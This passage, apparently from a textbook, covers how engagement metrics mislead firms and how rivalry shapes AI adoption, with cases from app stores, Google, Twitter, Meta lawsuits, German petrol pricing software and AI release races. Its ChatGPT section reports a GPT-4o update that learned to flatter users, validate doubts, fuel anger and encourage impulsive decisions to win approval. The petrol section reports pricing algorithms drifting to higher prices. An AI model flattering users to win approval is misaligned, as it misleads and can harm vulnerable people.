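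Some of the harm brought the store no extra revenue. The researchers took the 10,000 search terms that produced the most installs from advertisements and split them into thirds by how well the top advertisement performed. In the weakest third, extra advertisements did not raise revenue, and showing three or four reduced it. The store then tried a system that chooses the number of advertisements for each search term based on that term's recent revenue and installs. Over 22 days and 22.3 million users, this system earned about as much as always showing five advertisements and produced about 3% more installs.

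The new system still showed an average of 3.1 advertisements per search, three times the old number. Its target combines only revenue and installs. The researchers chose installs partly because the store can link each one to a particular search, which it cannot do with a user's decision to stop coming back. The system can therefore reduce immediate harm, but its target does not directly account for slower harm, such as users leaving.

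### How Google learned to show fewer advertisements

Google found that extra advertisements could cost it money, and it removed some. People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore all advertisements, so the revenue from an extra one shrinks over time.

This learning is hard to measure. Suppose a group of users sees extra advertisements for three months and then clicks on a smaller share of them. Their habits may have changed, or the added advertisements may be worse. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two explanations. After the three months, it showed this group and a control group identical pages. Any remaining difference in how often the two groups clicked had to come from what they had seen before.

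That method produces no result until the three months are over, so Google added another comparison. Each day it chose a new random set of users who normally saw the ordinary pages and showed them the extra advertisements for that day only. They saw the same pages as the long-term group but had not had months to get used to them. Engineers compared the two groups daily to track the habit as it formed.

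*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) reports that people became more willing to click on ads after seeing relevant ones that led to good pages, and less willing after seeing poor ones. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for this, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues write that the cut was good for both users and the business. They worked in Google's search advertising group and give no revenue figures, but Google would be unlikely to remove so many ads, its main source of income on phones, unless it believed the result.

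Some long experiments find no hidden harm to users. For nine years, Facebook showed no advertisements in the news feeds of a random group of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) measured how much 53,083 people valued Facebook by offering them money to deactivate their accounts. People who had seen no advertisements did not value it significantly more than everyone else. The effect of advertisements on users evidently depends on the product and on the advertisements themselves, so a company has to measure it for itself.

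### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies rank posts by predicting whether a user will like, share, reply to or linger on them. Twitter's own experiments showed that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with posts in chronological order. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 survey of 806 Twitter users on whether they wanted the posts the ranking chose.

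A browser extension collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown each participant, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, without seeing which list a post came from. The study reports differences in standard deviations (SD), and an effect of 0.2 SD is usually considered small.

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts that Twitter's ranking picked (by 0.06 SD), but the reverse was true for political posts (by 0.18 SD). Posts chosen by the ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. So in politics, the ranking raised engagement with posts that people would rather not have seen.

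The researchers then re-sorted each person's roughly 20 posts by whether the person wanted to see posts like them. The resulting feed was less angry and partisan, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. It had about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as before. Asking people what they want is therefore another proxy, and it can fail in different ways.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covers a single point in time. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found that ranking had no significant effect on political polarization after up to three months. The ratings are good evidence that engagement and approval can differ, but weaker evidence of lasting harm.

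### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that had done well in A/B tests, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI and The New York Times have each published a detailed account of what happened.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the update. After initial training, OpenAI's models write many responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from becoming sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree.

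The model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not mention sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

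OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. It reports that staff called this version HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. In its post, OpenAI mentions that its tests look at usage patterns but does not report this result. According to the Times, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for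 ChatGPT's tone, found that HH tried too hard to keep conversations going, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

The accounts also differ on how much the rollback fixed. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". The Times reports that this version, GG, was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

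Testing did not catch the problem because OpenAI relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to test it. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on such a test. The testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model raised that share by a fifth, an A/B test would need about 570,000 users per version to detect the rise reliably. OpenAI could not have run such a test in April 2025, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

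In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer post, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, give testers' impressions more weight, and let some volunteers try certain models before release. These promises are sensible, but they concern internal decisions, and outsiders can see only the models that OpenAI launches.

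### Choosing what to measure

A holdout group can reveal harm that builds up too slowly for a normal test to detect. Collis explains in slides also titled *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps one group of users out of all the thousands of A/B tests it runs each day. In the news app example, a holdout group would have overtaken everyone else in weekly clicks by the seventh week. But a company learns about the harm this way only after it has launched the change.

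Guardrail metrics reveal problems sooner, but only if the company picks the right one. The app store would have seen a problem with its extra advertisements if it had tracked daily engagement, but tracking searches per user would have made them look harmless. OpenAI's expert testers served as a guardrail, but the company overruled them.

A company can also choose a better proxy to begin with. Companies usually look for a metric that predicts the long-term goal, but raising that metric may not improve the goal, as Airbnb found when it increased long page views without increasing bookings. A shop that wants customers to spend more later needs a metric that causes later spending to rise when the shop improves it.

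Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, tried to build such a proxy for product search at Alibaba. Their system starts from 17 existing predictions about each product, such as the probability that a shopper will click on it or will spend more than a certain amount. One model, the actor, combines these into a single score, using weights that depend on the shopper and the search. Another model, the critic, estimates how much a shopper will spend over four days, given the shopper's characteristics and average score. If P is that average and Y the estimated spending, the engineers calculate

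relative causal effect = [Y(1.05 × P) − Y(P)] ÷ Y(P),

averaging spending over all shoppers. This is the percentage by which spending would rise if the shop raised the score by 5%. Training adjusts the actor's weights to make the effect as large as possible.

When the engineers trained the actor only to predict high spending, a 5% rise in the score raised estimated spending by 2.2%. Training on the causal effect raised this to 3.1%. Adding a term that rewards the actor for ranking shoppers correctly by spending, after allowing for their characteristics, raised it to 5.3%. With this ranking term but not the causal one, the increase was 4.8%, so the causal calculation accounts for less of the improvement than the paper's title suggests.

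All of these percentages are the critic's estimates from past data, and a factor missing from that data, such as a coming holiday, could affect both what people look at and what they spend. The live test is more convincing. Over 41 days, shoppers who got the new score spent 0.36% more than those who got Alibaba's usual one, which is based on expected sales. The engineers do not give a margin of error.

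Their results also depended heavily on the goal. When they set the goal to clicks over four days, the actor put 99.9% of its weight on the probability of a click. When they set it to spending, that share fell to 40%, and much of the rest went to the probability of a valuable purchase. A causal proxy is built around whatever goal the company chooses, so this one, built around four days of spending, would not protect a shopper who regrets a purchase in the second week, or a company that chose the wrong goal.

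### What engagement costs in court

Some harms never lower a company's metrics, and people have gone to court over them. Dozens of American states sued Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive for children. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its apps, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

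The settlement ended that trial in its second week. Meta (2026) said it would pay about $18 billion over ten years, but $5.3 billion of that is due only if YouTube and TikTok make matching payments and adopt similar limits. The agreement still needed a court's approval when the California Attorney General announced it.

The full sum, spread over ten years, is $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. That is less than the $2.5 billion a year a 1% rise in conversions might bring in. The amount does not depend on how long teenagers spend on the apps in future, so it does not make an extra minute of their time less profitable.

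Under the settlement, users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. Meta will block their access between midnight and 6 am by default and prompt them after every 15 minutes of continuous use. They will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalized by a recommender system. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

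New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, won its own case. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports a $375 million penalty and an order to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. The judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, which is looser than the limit Meta accepted elsewhere.

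The cost of the remaining lawsuits is unclear. More than 6,000 cases are pending in two large groups, one in California's courts and one in the federal courts. Judges picked a few as test cases to show both sides what juries would decide and what the rest might be worth. In the first to reach a verdict, a jury awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million from Meta and Google, and Meta is appealing. Nobody can estimate an average from one verdict, but at $6 million each, 6,000 cases would cost $36 billion.

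Companies have since settled other test cases before trial. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Snap, Meta, TikTok and YouTube all settled with two teenagers for undisclosed sums. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, because it is hard to prove that a particular feature harmed a particular person, but that they fear a massive verdict. When a settlement is confidential, the companies' own engineers and other plaintiffs have less idea of what an addictive feature will eventually cost.

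### Do companies correct themselves?

On an optimistic reading, these cases show companies learning. Google gave up advertising revenue that its short tests indicated it could keep. OpenAI withdrew a popular model within days and published an unusually frank explanation. Milli and colleagues cite evidence from several platforms that using survey answers in ranking can bring more people back, so treating users better sometimes benefits the company too.

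A less flattering reading is that companies correct only the harms that hurt their own metrics or lead to lawsuits. Google acted when it found that poor advertisements reduced later clicks. OpenAI withdrew the version that its most vocal users were mocking in public, but kept its less conspicuous predecessor for months. The app store reduced its loss of installs but still showed three times as many advertisements as before. Meta introduced some protections for teenagers in 2024, after the states had sued. It agreed only as part of a settlement to a daily limit that teenagers cannot turn off.

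The less flattering reading fits the evidence better, though companies partly decide which harms show up in their metrics. Google's short tests would never have shown that people were learning to ignore advertisements. Google found this out because it was willing to run studies lasting three months. A company that doesn't run longer studies can continue to believe its short tests even when they miss a harm like this.

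Either way, the correction comes after deployment. A two-week test can be enough to justify a launch, but Google needed about three months to measure a change in habits, and the states' case against Meta took nearly three years to settle. Harms that appear this slowly do little to delay a launch, although they can lead a company to reverse it or pay for it later.

Competition can also undo a correction. Six months after the rollback, amid internal alarm about its rivals, OpenAI had a goal of raising daily users by 5%. Meta will tighten its limits for teenagers only if its rivals agree to do the same, because it expects teenagers who reach a limit on one app to move to another. The tighter limits would be one hour per app and a longer block at night.

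## How a rival's adoption changes a firm's decision

The profit a firm makes from a machine learning system can depend on what its rivals do, as can the cost of Meta's limits for teenagers. A rival's system can also cost a firm money even if the firm changes nothing.

### A game with two firms

Imagine two firms, A and B, that sell similar products and earn $10 million a year each. If only one adopts a machine learning system, customers switch to that firm, so its profit rises to $13 million and the other's falls to $6 million. If both adopt, each earns $8 million. In the table, A's profit comes first.

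| | B does not adopt | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A does not adopt | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| A adopts | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

Adopting is the better choice for A whatever B does. If B doesn't adopt, adopting raises A's profit from $10 million to $13 million, and if B does, from $6 million to $8 million. The same is true for B, so both adopt and each earns $2 million less than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms could promise each other not to adopt, but either would gain $3 million by breaking the promise while the other kept it, and competition law would probably forbid the deal anyway.

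If two shops both adopt better models for advertising, they may bid against each other for the same shoppers, sell about as much as before and pay more for each advertisement. If both firms use machine learning to cut costs and then compete by lowering prices, their customers can gain at the firms' expense.

Suppose each firm instead earned $12 million when both adopt, and the other payoffs stayed the same. Each firm would still do better by adopting, earning $13 million rather than $10 million if its rival doesn't adopt, and $12 million rather than $6 million if it does. But both firms would now earn more than if neither had adopted. A system that makes returned goods cheaper to process might have this effect if neither firm passed the savings on to customers.

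The two games also differ in how one firm's adoption affects the other's incentive to adopt quickly. In game one, adopting is worth $3 million a year to the first firm to adopt and $2 million to the second, so the second has less reason to rush. In game two, it is worth $3 million a year to the first and $6 million to the second. Economists call the adoption decisions in game two strategic complements because a rival's adoption makes a firm's own more valuable.

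### What an A/B test leaves out

A firm cannot learn from an A/B test which of these games it is playing, because both groups of customers face the same rivals. If A runs the test before B adopts, it compares 13 with 10 and finds a 30% lift in either game.

Testing after B has adopted doesn't solve the problem. In the first game, A would compare a profit of $8 million with one of $6 million and correctly conclude that it should adopt. But the test wouldn't show that B's adoption had cut A's profit from $10 million to $6 million, because that fall affected both groups equally. A would measure the same $2 million gain if B's adoption had done no harm and A's own adoption raised its profit from $10 million to $12 million.

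A long-term holdout group has the same limitation, because it also consists of the firm's own customers. Firm A can see from its accounts that profit has fallen from 10 to 8, but prices, wages and customers' tastes will have changed as well. Separating these effects would require comparing many similar markets in which no firm, one firm or every firm had adopted machine learning, and a single company rarely has such data.

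A test can therefore correctly show what one firm should do and still overstate what the industry will gain. If every firm in the first game reported its lift, someone who added up the results would expect profits to rise by 30%, but they fall by 20%.

### Why a monopolist may be in less of a hurry

A firm without rivals has nobody to take customers from, and it may already earn a good profit from the product that a new technology would replace. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, worked out how this affects the value of an invention that lowers production costs. He compared a monopolist with an inventor who licenses the same invention to competing firms.

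Suppose, for example, that customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist maximizes profit by charging $80, which sells 20 units for a profit of $400. If an invention cuts the unit cost to $50, the best price is $75, which sells 25 units for a profit of $625. The invention is worth the $225 increase in profit to the monopolist.

Competing firms would have been selling at cost, so they would have sold 40 units at $60 each. The inventor can charge them a royalty of $10 a unit, which is what they save, and collect $400. The invention is worth more with competing firms because it lowers the cost of 40 units instead of 25.

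| New unit cost | Value to the monopolist | Value to the inventor under competition |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $225 | $400 |
| $10 | $1,625 | $2,025 |

With the larger invention, both would charge $55 and earn $2,025. But the monopolist was already earning $400, so it would gain $400 less. Arrow wrote that existing monopoly power "acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation".

The result depends on the monopoly being secure. Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent or enter, and he counted a temporary monopoly as closer to competition. If a newcomer could use the invention to take the whole market, the monopolist would lose its $400 by doing nothing, so it would no longer have a reason to hold back. So a large market share today is weak evidence that a company will be slow to adopt AI.

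*Product Innovation Incentives*, a reply to Arrow, shows that a monopolist can have a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer when the innovation is a new product instead of a cheaper way to make the old one. A company that sells both products can set their prices together, whereas a newcomer has to compete with the old product. In one of the paper's models, the monopolist has more to gain only if the new product is better than the old one. Arrow's argument therefore applies better to an AI system that cuts a support centre's costs than to a new AI service.

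### Why identical firms adopt at different times

In the two-firm game, adoption is a single choice, but firms also choose when to adopt. New technology usually gets cheaper, so a firm that waits gives up some profit but pays less. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, analysed this choice for two firms that each have to take account of the other.

A firm that delays for a year loses that year's extra profit. In return it saves a year's interest on the price, plus the amount by which the price falls. It should adopt when the two sides are equal:

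yearly gain from adopting = (interest rate + rate at which the price falls) × price.

Suppose the interest rate is 5% and a system costs $100 million today, with the price falling at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Two firms each earn $10 million a year before either adopts it. If only one adopts, it earns $18 million a year and its rival earns $8 million. Once both have adopted, each earns $12 million. The first adopter gains $8 million a year and should wait until the price falls to $32 million, 5.7 years from today. The second gains only $4 million a year, because its earnings rise from $8 million to $12 million, and should wait until the price falls to $16 million, 9.2 years from today.

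The firms are identical and know everything about the technology, yet they adopt three and a half years apart. *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) shows that adoption stays spread out even as the number of firms approaches infinity, provided that each adoption makes the next one less valuable. Some late firms may therefore be waiting for a lower price because their rivals have already taken the larger gains, so slow diffusion does not prove that late firms are badly run or ill-informed.

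### The race to be first

Reinganum assumed that each firm fixes its adoption date at the start and keeps to it. But a firm that can change its plans will not accept being second, because in the example the first adopter's future profits, minus the price of the system, are worth $220 million today, and the second's are worth $210 million.

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) worked out what happens when firms can see each other's moves and react at once. If A plans to adopt after 5.7 years, B does better by adopting slightly before A. A then has a reason to adopt even sooner, and so on. The process stops at the date when adopting first is worth no more than adopting second. In the example, that date comes after 1.4 years, when the system still costs about $75 million.

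| | First firm adopts | Second firm adopts | Value to the first | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates fixed in advance | 5.7 years | 9.2 years | $220 million | $210 million |
| Each can react | 1.4 years | 9.2 years | $203 million | $203 million |
| Neither ever adopts | | | $200 million | $200 million |

Rivalry brings the first adoption forward by more than four years and eliminates most of the firms' potential gains. The second firm adopts no earlier than it otherwise would. Such a race can therefore produce one noticeably early deployment without much changing when the technology becomes common.

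The race depends on a large first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share from deploying first. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date. In this example, cutting the lone adopter's profit from $18 million to $16 million makes the gain small enough. If both firms wait 12.6 years, each gets $217.0 million in value, while a firm that adopts before then gets at most $216.6 million. The firms could still race to adopt early, so the outcome depends partly on what each expects the other to do.

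A firm also has to notice a rival's move before it can respond. An online shop can see a rival's chatbot on the day it appears, but may never learn that the rival has a better fraud-detection model. In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Hendricks adds uncertainty about whether the rival can innovate at all. Each firm then keeps some of the gain from waiting, because it isn't sure that the other will adopt first.

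The evidence that firms race their rivals to adopt new technology is mixed. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of this research, describes a study of American daily newspapers deciding whether to install offset printing presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new presses. The theory predicts this, but a town that could no longer support two papers may also have been a worse place to invest. A British study of computer-controlled machine tools found little sign that the number or order of earlier adopters affected a firm's decision. The firm's size and its expectations about future prices mattered more.

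A firm that rents a language model may have a shorter lead than the firms in these studies, because a rival can rent the same model within weeks. It then gains little from being first unless it gets something that lasts, such as customers who stay or data that improve its service. AI developers also race when they choose when to release a risky model, but part of the risk falls on people outside the industry.

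### Learning from the firm that goes first

Going first can also be a mistake. A firm that adopts an untested technology pays to find out whether it works, and its rivals may learn the answer for free. Hoppe shows that firms try to adopt before their rivals when success is likely, but prefer to let a rival try first when failure is likely enough. A slightly lower chance of success can leave both firms better off, because they stop sacrificing profits to adopt first. Hoppe also cites research on 50 product markets in which almost half of the pioneers failed and late entrants did better on average.

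Arrow noted that putting information to productive use "is bound to reveal it, at least in part". Web companies learn from what their rivals reveal this way. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) write in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that "following taillights is easier than innovating in isolation". Only 10 to 20% of Bing's own ideas succeeded, but features that competitors had tested and launched to all their users succeeded more often. Other search engines also copied Bing's successful changes.

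The paper doesn't give a success rate for copied features, but a rough calculation shows why it could be much higher. If 10% of a rival's ideas work and it launches those that pass a standard test, about 78% of what it launches really works. Say a feature that works for one search engine has a 60% chance of working for another, while a feature that doesn't work has the usual 10% chance. The success rate for copied features is then

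0.78 × 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.10 = 0.49.

The copying firm needs about two tests for each idea that works, instead of ten. It can also trust a positive result more, because only about 3% of the copied features that passed its test would be false wins, compared with 22% of its own new ideas that passed.

The 60% figure is invented, and the real one will vary. MSN's home page gained from opening links in new tabs, but the same change seemed to help less when the major search engines tried it on their results pages. According to the same paper, a company that copies a spectacular result will probably get a smaller one. A rival may also have kept a feature because of a misleading metric. For example, an app store that copied another store's extra advertisements would also slowly lose users.

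Copying speeds up adoption once one firm has gone first, but it also reduces the reward for going first. Copying works best for features a rival can see. An engineer can copy longer headlines from a screenshot, but a ranking model's design and training data stay inside the company that built it.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

AI gives firms another reason to wait, because the technology is getting better as well as cheaper. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy now, run a limited pilot, or wait until the next period. It treats the choice as a real option, which is a right to invest later without an obligation to do so. The paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specializes in AI.

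In the model, a system's yearly benefit is the firm's own skill with AI multiplied by the AI's quality. Skill starts at 0.8 and quality at 1. Full deployment costs 2, which the firm cannot recover. On average, quality will rise to 1.8 by the next period, but nobody knows the exact figure.

If the firm deploys now, it earns 0.8 and pays 2, for a loss of 1.2. Running the system raises its skill to 1. But because the firm built the system around today's AI, it captures only a fifth of the improvement in the first version of the example, and gets a quality of 1.16 instead of 1.8. After a 5% discount for the delay, the second period is worth 1.10, so the firm loses about 0.10 overall.

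A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing directly, but it raises the firm's skill to 1.2. The firm then sees how good the new AI is and deploys it only if deployment will be profitable, so it can lose no more than 0.12. Waiting also lets the firm decide later, and it costs nothing, but the firm learns nothing by waiting.

| Expected quality next period | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
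|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress can therefore delay full deployment. When expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and the firm captures only a fifth of the improvement, the value of deploying now rises by about 0.11 and the value of the pilot rises by 0.61. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect even if the average stays the same, because a firm that has not committed can benefit from good surprises and ignore bad ones. A firm that can easily switch to a newer model has much less reason to wait.

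A pilot is better than waiting only if the firm learns something worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari argues that the lessons, such as how to measure the quality of the output or which cases need a person's judgement, should still be useful after the model changes. A firm may learn very little of this from a polished demonstration of one model.

Tewari represents competition by subtracting a cost of delay from the values of piloting and waiting. If that cost is 0.3 in the first row of the table, piloting is worth −0.183 and waiting −0.286, so the best choice is to deploy at a loss of 0.098. The firm adopts a system that loses money because staying out would lose more, much as a firm in the first game accepts a payoff of 8 to avoid 6. But the model doesn't derive the cost of delay, and Tewari leaves the interaction between several adopters to later work. The model therefore shows how rivalry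 could override caution, but not how often it does.

The value of waiting also depends on how hard a deployment is to reverse. A company can switch off a new ranking model on its website within minutes, and it earns money from the model while testing it, so it has little to gain from waiting. Waiting is more valuable to a manufacturer that must rebuild a production line or to a bank that must retrain thousands of staff.

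### What firms do when they learn about their rivals

Business groups often present pressure from rivals as a fact. BIAC's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a submission by the group that represents business at the OECD, says that "non-adoption risks competitive disadvantage". It offers little evidence beyond an asset manager's article about an AI arms race. The effect of rivals' adoption is hard to measure, because firms in one industry may adopt AI at the same time for a shared reason, such as a tax break or a shortage of workers, without influencing each other.

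Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, avoided this problem with an experiment inside a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms. They asked each firm what share of its competitors, meaning firms of similar size in the same sector, used robots and AI. They then told a random half of the firms the true figures and asked all of them about their plans for 2027. Because the half was random, a difference in plans between the two groups can be attributed to learning about rivals.

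UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?* reports that 93% of firms underestimated their competitors' use of at least one of the technologies. The average estimate was 24.6 percentage points too low, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*.

Among firms that learned their rivals' true adoption rate, 44.3% planned to use robots by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others. The difference was about 11 percentage points among firms that had most underestimated their rivals' adoption, and there was little or no effect on firms whose guesses had been close. Cullen and colleagues estimate that when a firm expects one percentage point more of its competitors to adopt advanced technology, it becomes 0.704 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt robots.

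The experiment found no significant effect on plans to use AI, though it could not rule out a modest one. About half the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase, and firms' guesses about rivals' use of AI were already more accurate. The researchers also suggest that a rival's robots are a clearer signal than its AI. Italian manufacturers have used robots for decades and know what they can do, whereas a competitor with a chatbot may only be experimenting.

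A follow-up did find an effect for AI. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,300 firms in 12 EU countries and told half of them how many similar firms were investing in AI, both at home and in Germany, France and Italy. The informed firms then expected to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI over the next year, against 8.33% for the rest (UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?*). When a firm expected one more percentage point of its domestic peers to invest in AI, the share of investment it expected to devote to AI rose by 0.570 percentage points.

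The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because they measured different things. The Italian survey measured whether a firm planned to use AI at all, so firms that already planned to could not show an increase. The European one measured how much firms would spend, which can rise even among firms that already use AI.

If firms react to each other this strongly, a subsidy that persuades some of them to adopt robots could eventually lead more than three times as many to adopt. Suppose it directly persuades 1% of firms. At the Italian rate, other firms' response adds 0.704%, the response to that adds 0.704² = 0.496%, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.704) = 3.4%. This is an upper estimate, because firms can respond to a rival's adoption only if they notice it. Most evidently don't, so much of the competitive pressure to adopt AI may never reach the people who decide.

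The experiments provide less evidence about why firms respond. Firms may fear losing customers, or they may take a rival's adoption as evidence that the technology works, as Bing's engineers did. In Italy, firms with high profit margins responded most, and the researchers think both motives influenced firms. In the European study, news about foreign firms had no significant effect. Fear of losing customers would explain this better, since many builders and service firms have no foreign competitors. If firms were only learning whether AI works, the result would be a little surprising, because AI should work much the same across a border.

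Both experiments measured plans. A manager who has just learned that the company is behind may report an ambitious plan and then never get the budget to carry it out. Surveying the same firms again could show whether they did what they planned.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best evidence on what happens after rivals adopt comes from petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. The software learns from past prices, sales and costs, and changes a station's prices automatically. German stations must report every price change to a public authority immediately, so the researchers had a complete record of prices. The same rule lets each station's software track its rivals' prices.

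No record showed which stations had bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from the stations' behaviour. They looked for sudden changes in measures such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to a competitor. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. The 2021 version of their study identified about 30% of stations as adopters. A later version, which used four measures instead of three, found about 20%. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

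Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each station would. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, whoever manages them.

Stations with no competitor in their postcode area had no significant gain. In areas with two stations, average margins did not change if only one had adopted. If both had, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%. Prices rose by 4 cents per litre, adding €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. In an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report a similar rise of almost 40% from the later version, in areas where both or all three stations had adopted.

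The software apparently learned that price cuts are unprofitable. Where both stations had it, each became more likely to match a rival's cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. Suppose a station sells 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents a litre, earning €800, and a 2-cent price cut would raise its sales by 50% if its rival took a day to respond. It would then earn 15,000 × 6 cents = €900. If the rival matches the cut within minutes, the station gains no customers and earns 10,000 × 6 cents = €600, so neither station has a reason to cut first when both respond that fast.

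Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, which suggests that the software took time to learn to set higher prices. The researchers had no direct evidence of illegal conduct, and they could not tell whether competing stations used the same software. Competition law in most countries forbids companies to agree on prices, but two programs can arrive at high prices without any communication between their owners.

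This case resembles the second game, in which both firms gain by adopting, except that a lone adopter gains nothing and drivers pay for the higher margins. It also shows that a company's own test can understate the value of adoption. A station that tried the software for two weeks while its rival set prices by hand would probably have found no rise in its margin. Even if the rival had adopted on the same day, the trial would have ended almost a year before margins rose.

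## How competition between AI developers affects release dates

A petrol station that adopts pricing software too early risks mainly its own money, but an AI developer that releases a model too early can also harm people who never use it. For example, criminals could use the model to break into a hospital's computers.

### Two developers and an uncertain risk

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, analyse the choice of release date with two developers and two periods. Each developer can release its model now, test it now and perhaps release it later, or never release it. A developer with a safe model and no competition earns a profit of 1 per period. With probability λ, the model is unsafe and causes a disaster as soon as it comes out. The developer then pays L in liability and withdraws the model. The expected profit from the first period alone is

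E = (1 − λ) − λL.

A developer that waits can test its model in the first period. The test never rejects a safe model, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability β. If λ, the chance that the model is unsafe before testing, is 10% and β is 80%, a model that passes still has a 2.2% chance of being unsafe.

Because developers build their models in similar ways, the risks are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the probability that both models are safe is

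S = (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

Developers that release together split the market equally. If one releases a safe model first, it keeps a share k, more than half of the market, after its rival arrives. This could happen because users' prompts and corrections help improve the model, or because customers don't want to leave an assistant that knows their habits. A developer with a better model can also use it to build the next one faster. Choi and colleagues do not estimate k, and they cite research suggesting that the data advantage may be weaker when rivals can get the same data.

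### When both release too early

Suppose first that testing is perfect. Waiting then reveals whether a model is safe without harming anyone, so if E is negative, the two developers together earn most by waiting. But each is tempted to go first, because a head start pays off if both models turn out to be safe. If both periods count equally, the gain from a head start is

G = S × (k − ½).

If the rival waits, a developer that releases now changes its own profit by E + G, where −E is the expected loss. If the rival also releases now, they share the market and therefore the expected loss, so the change is E/2 + G. The outcome depends on how G compares with −E.

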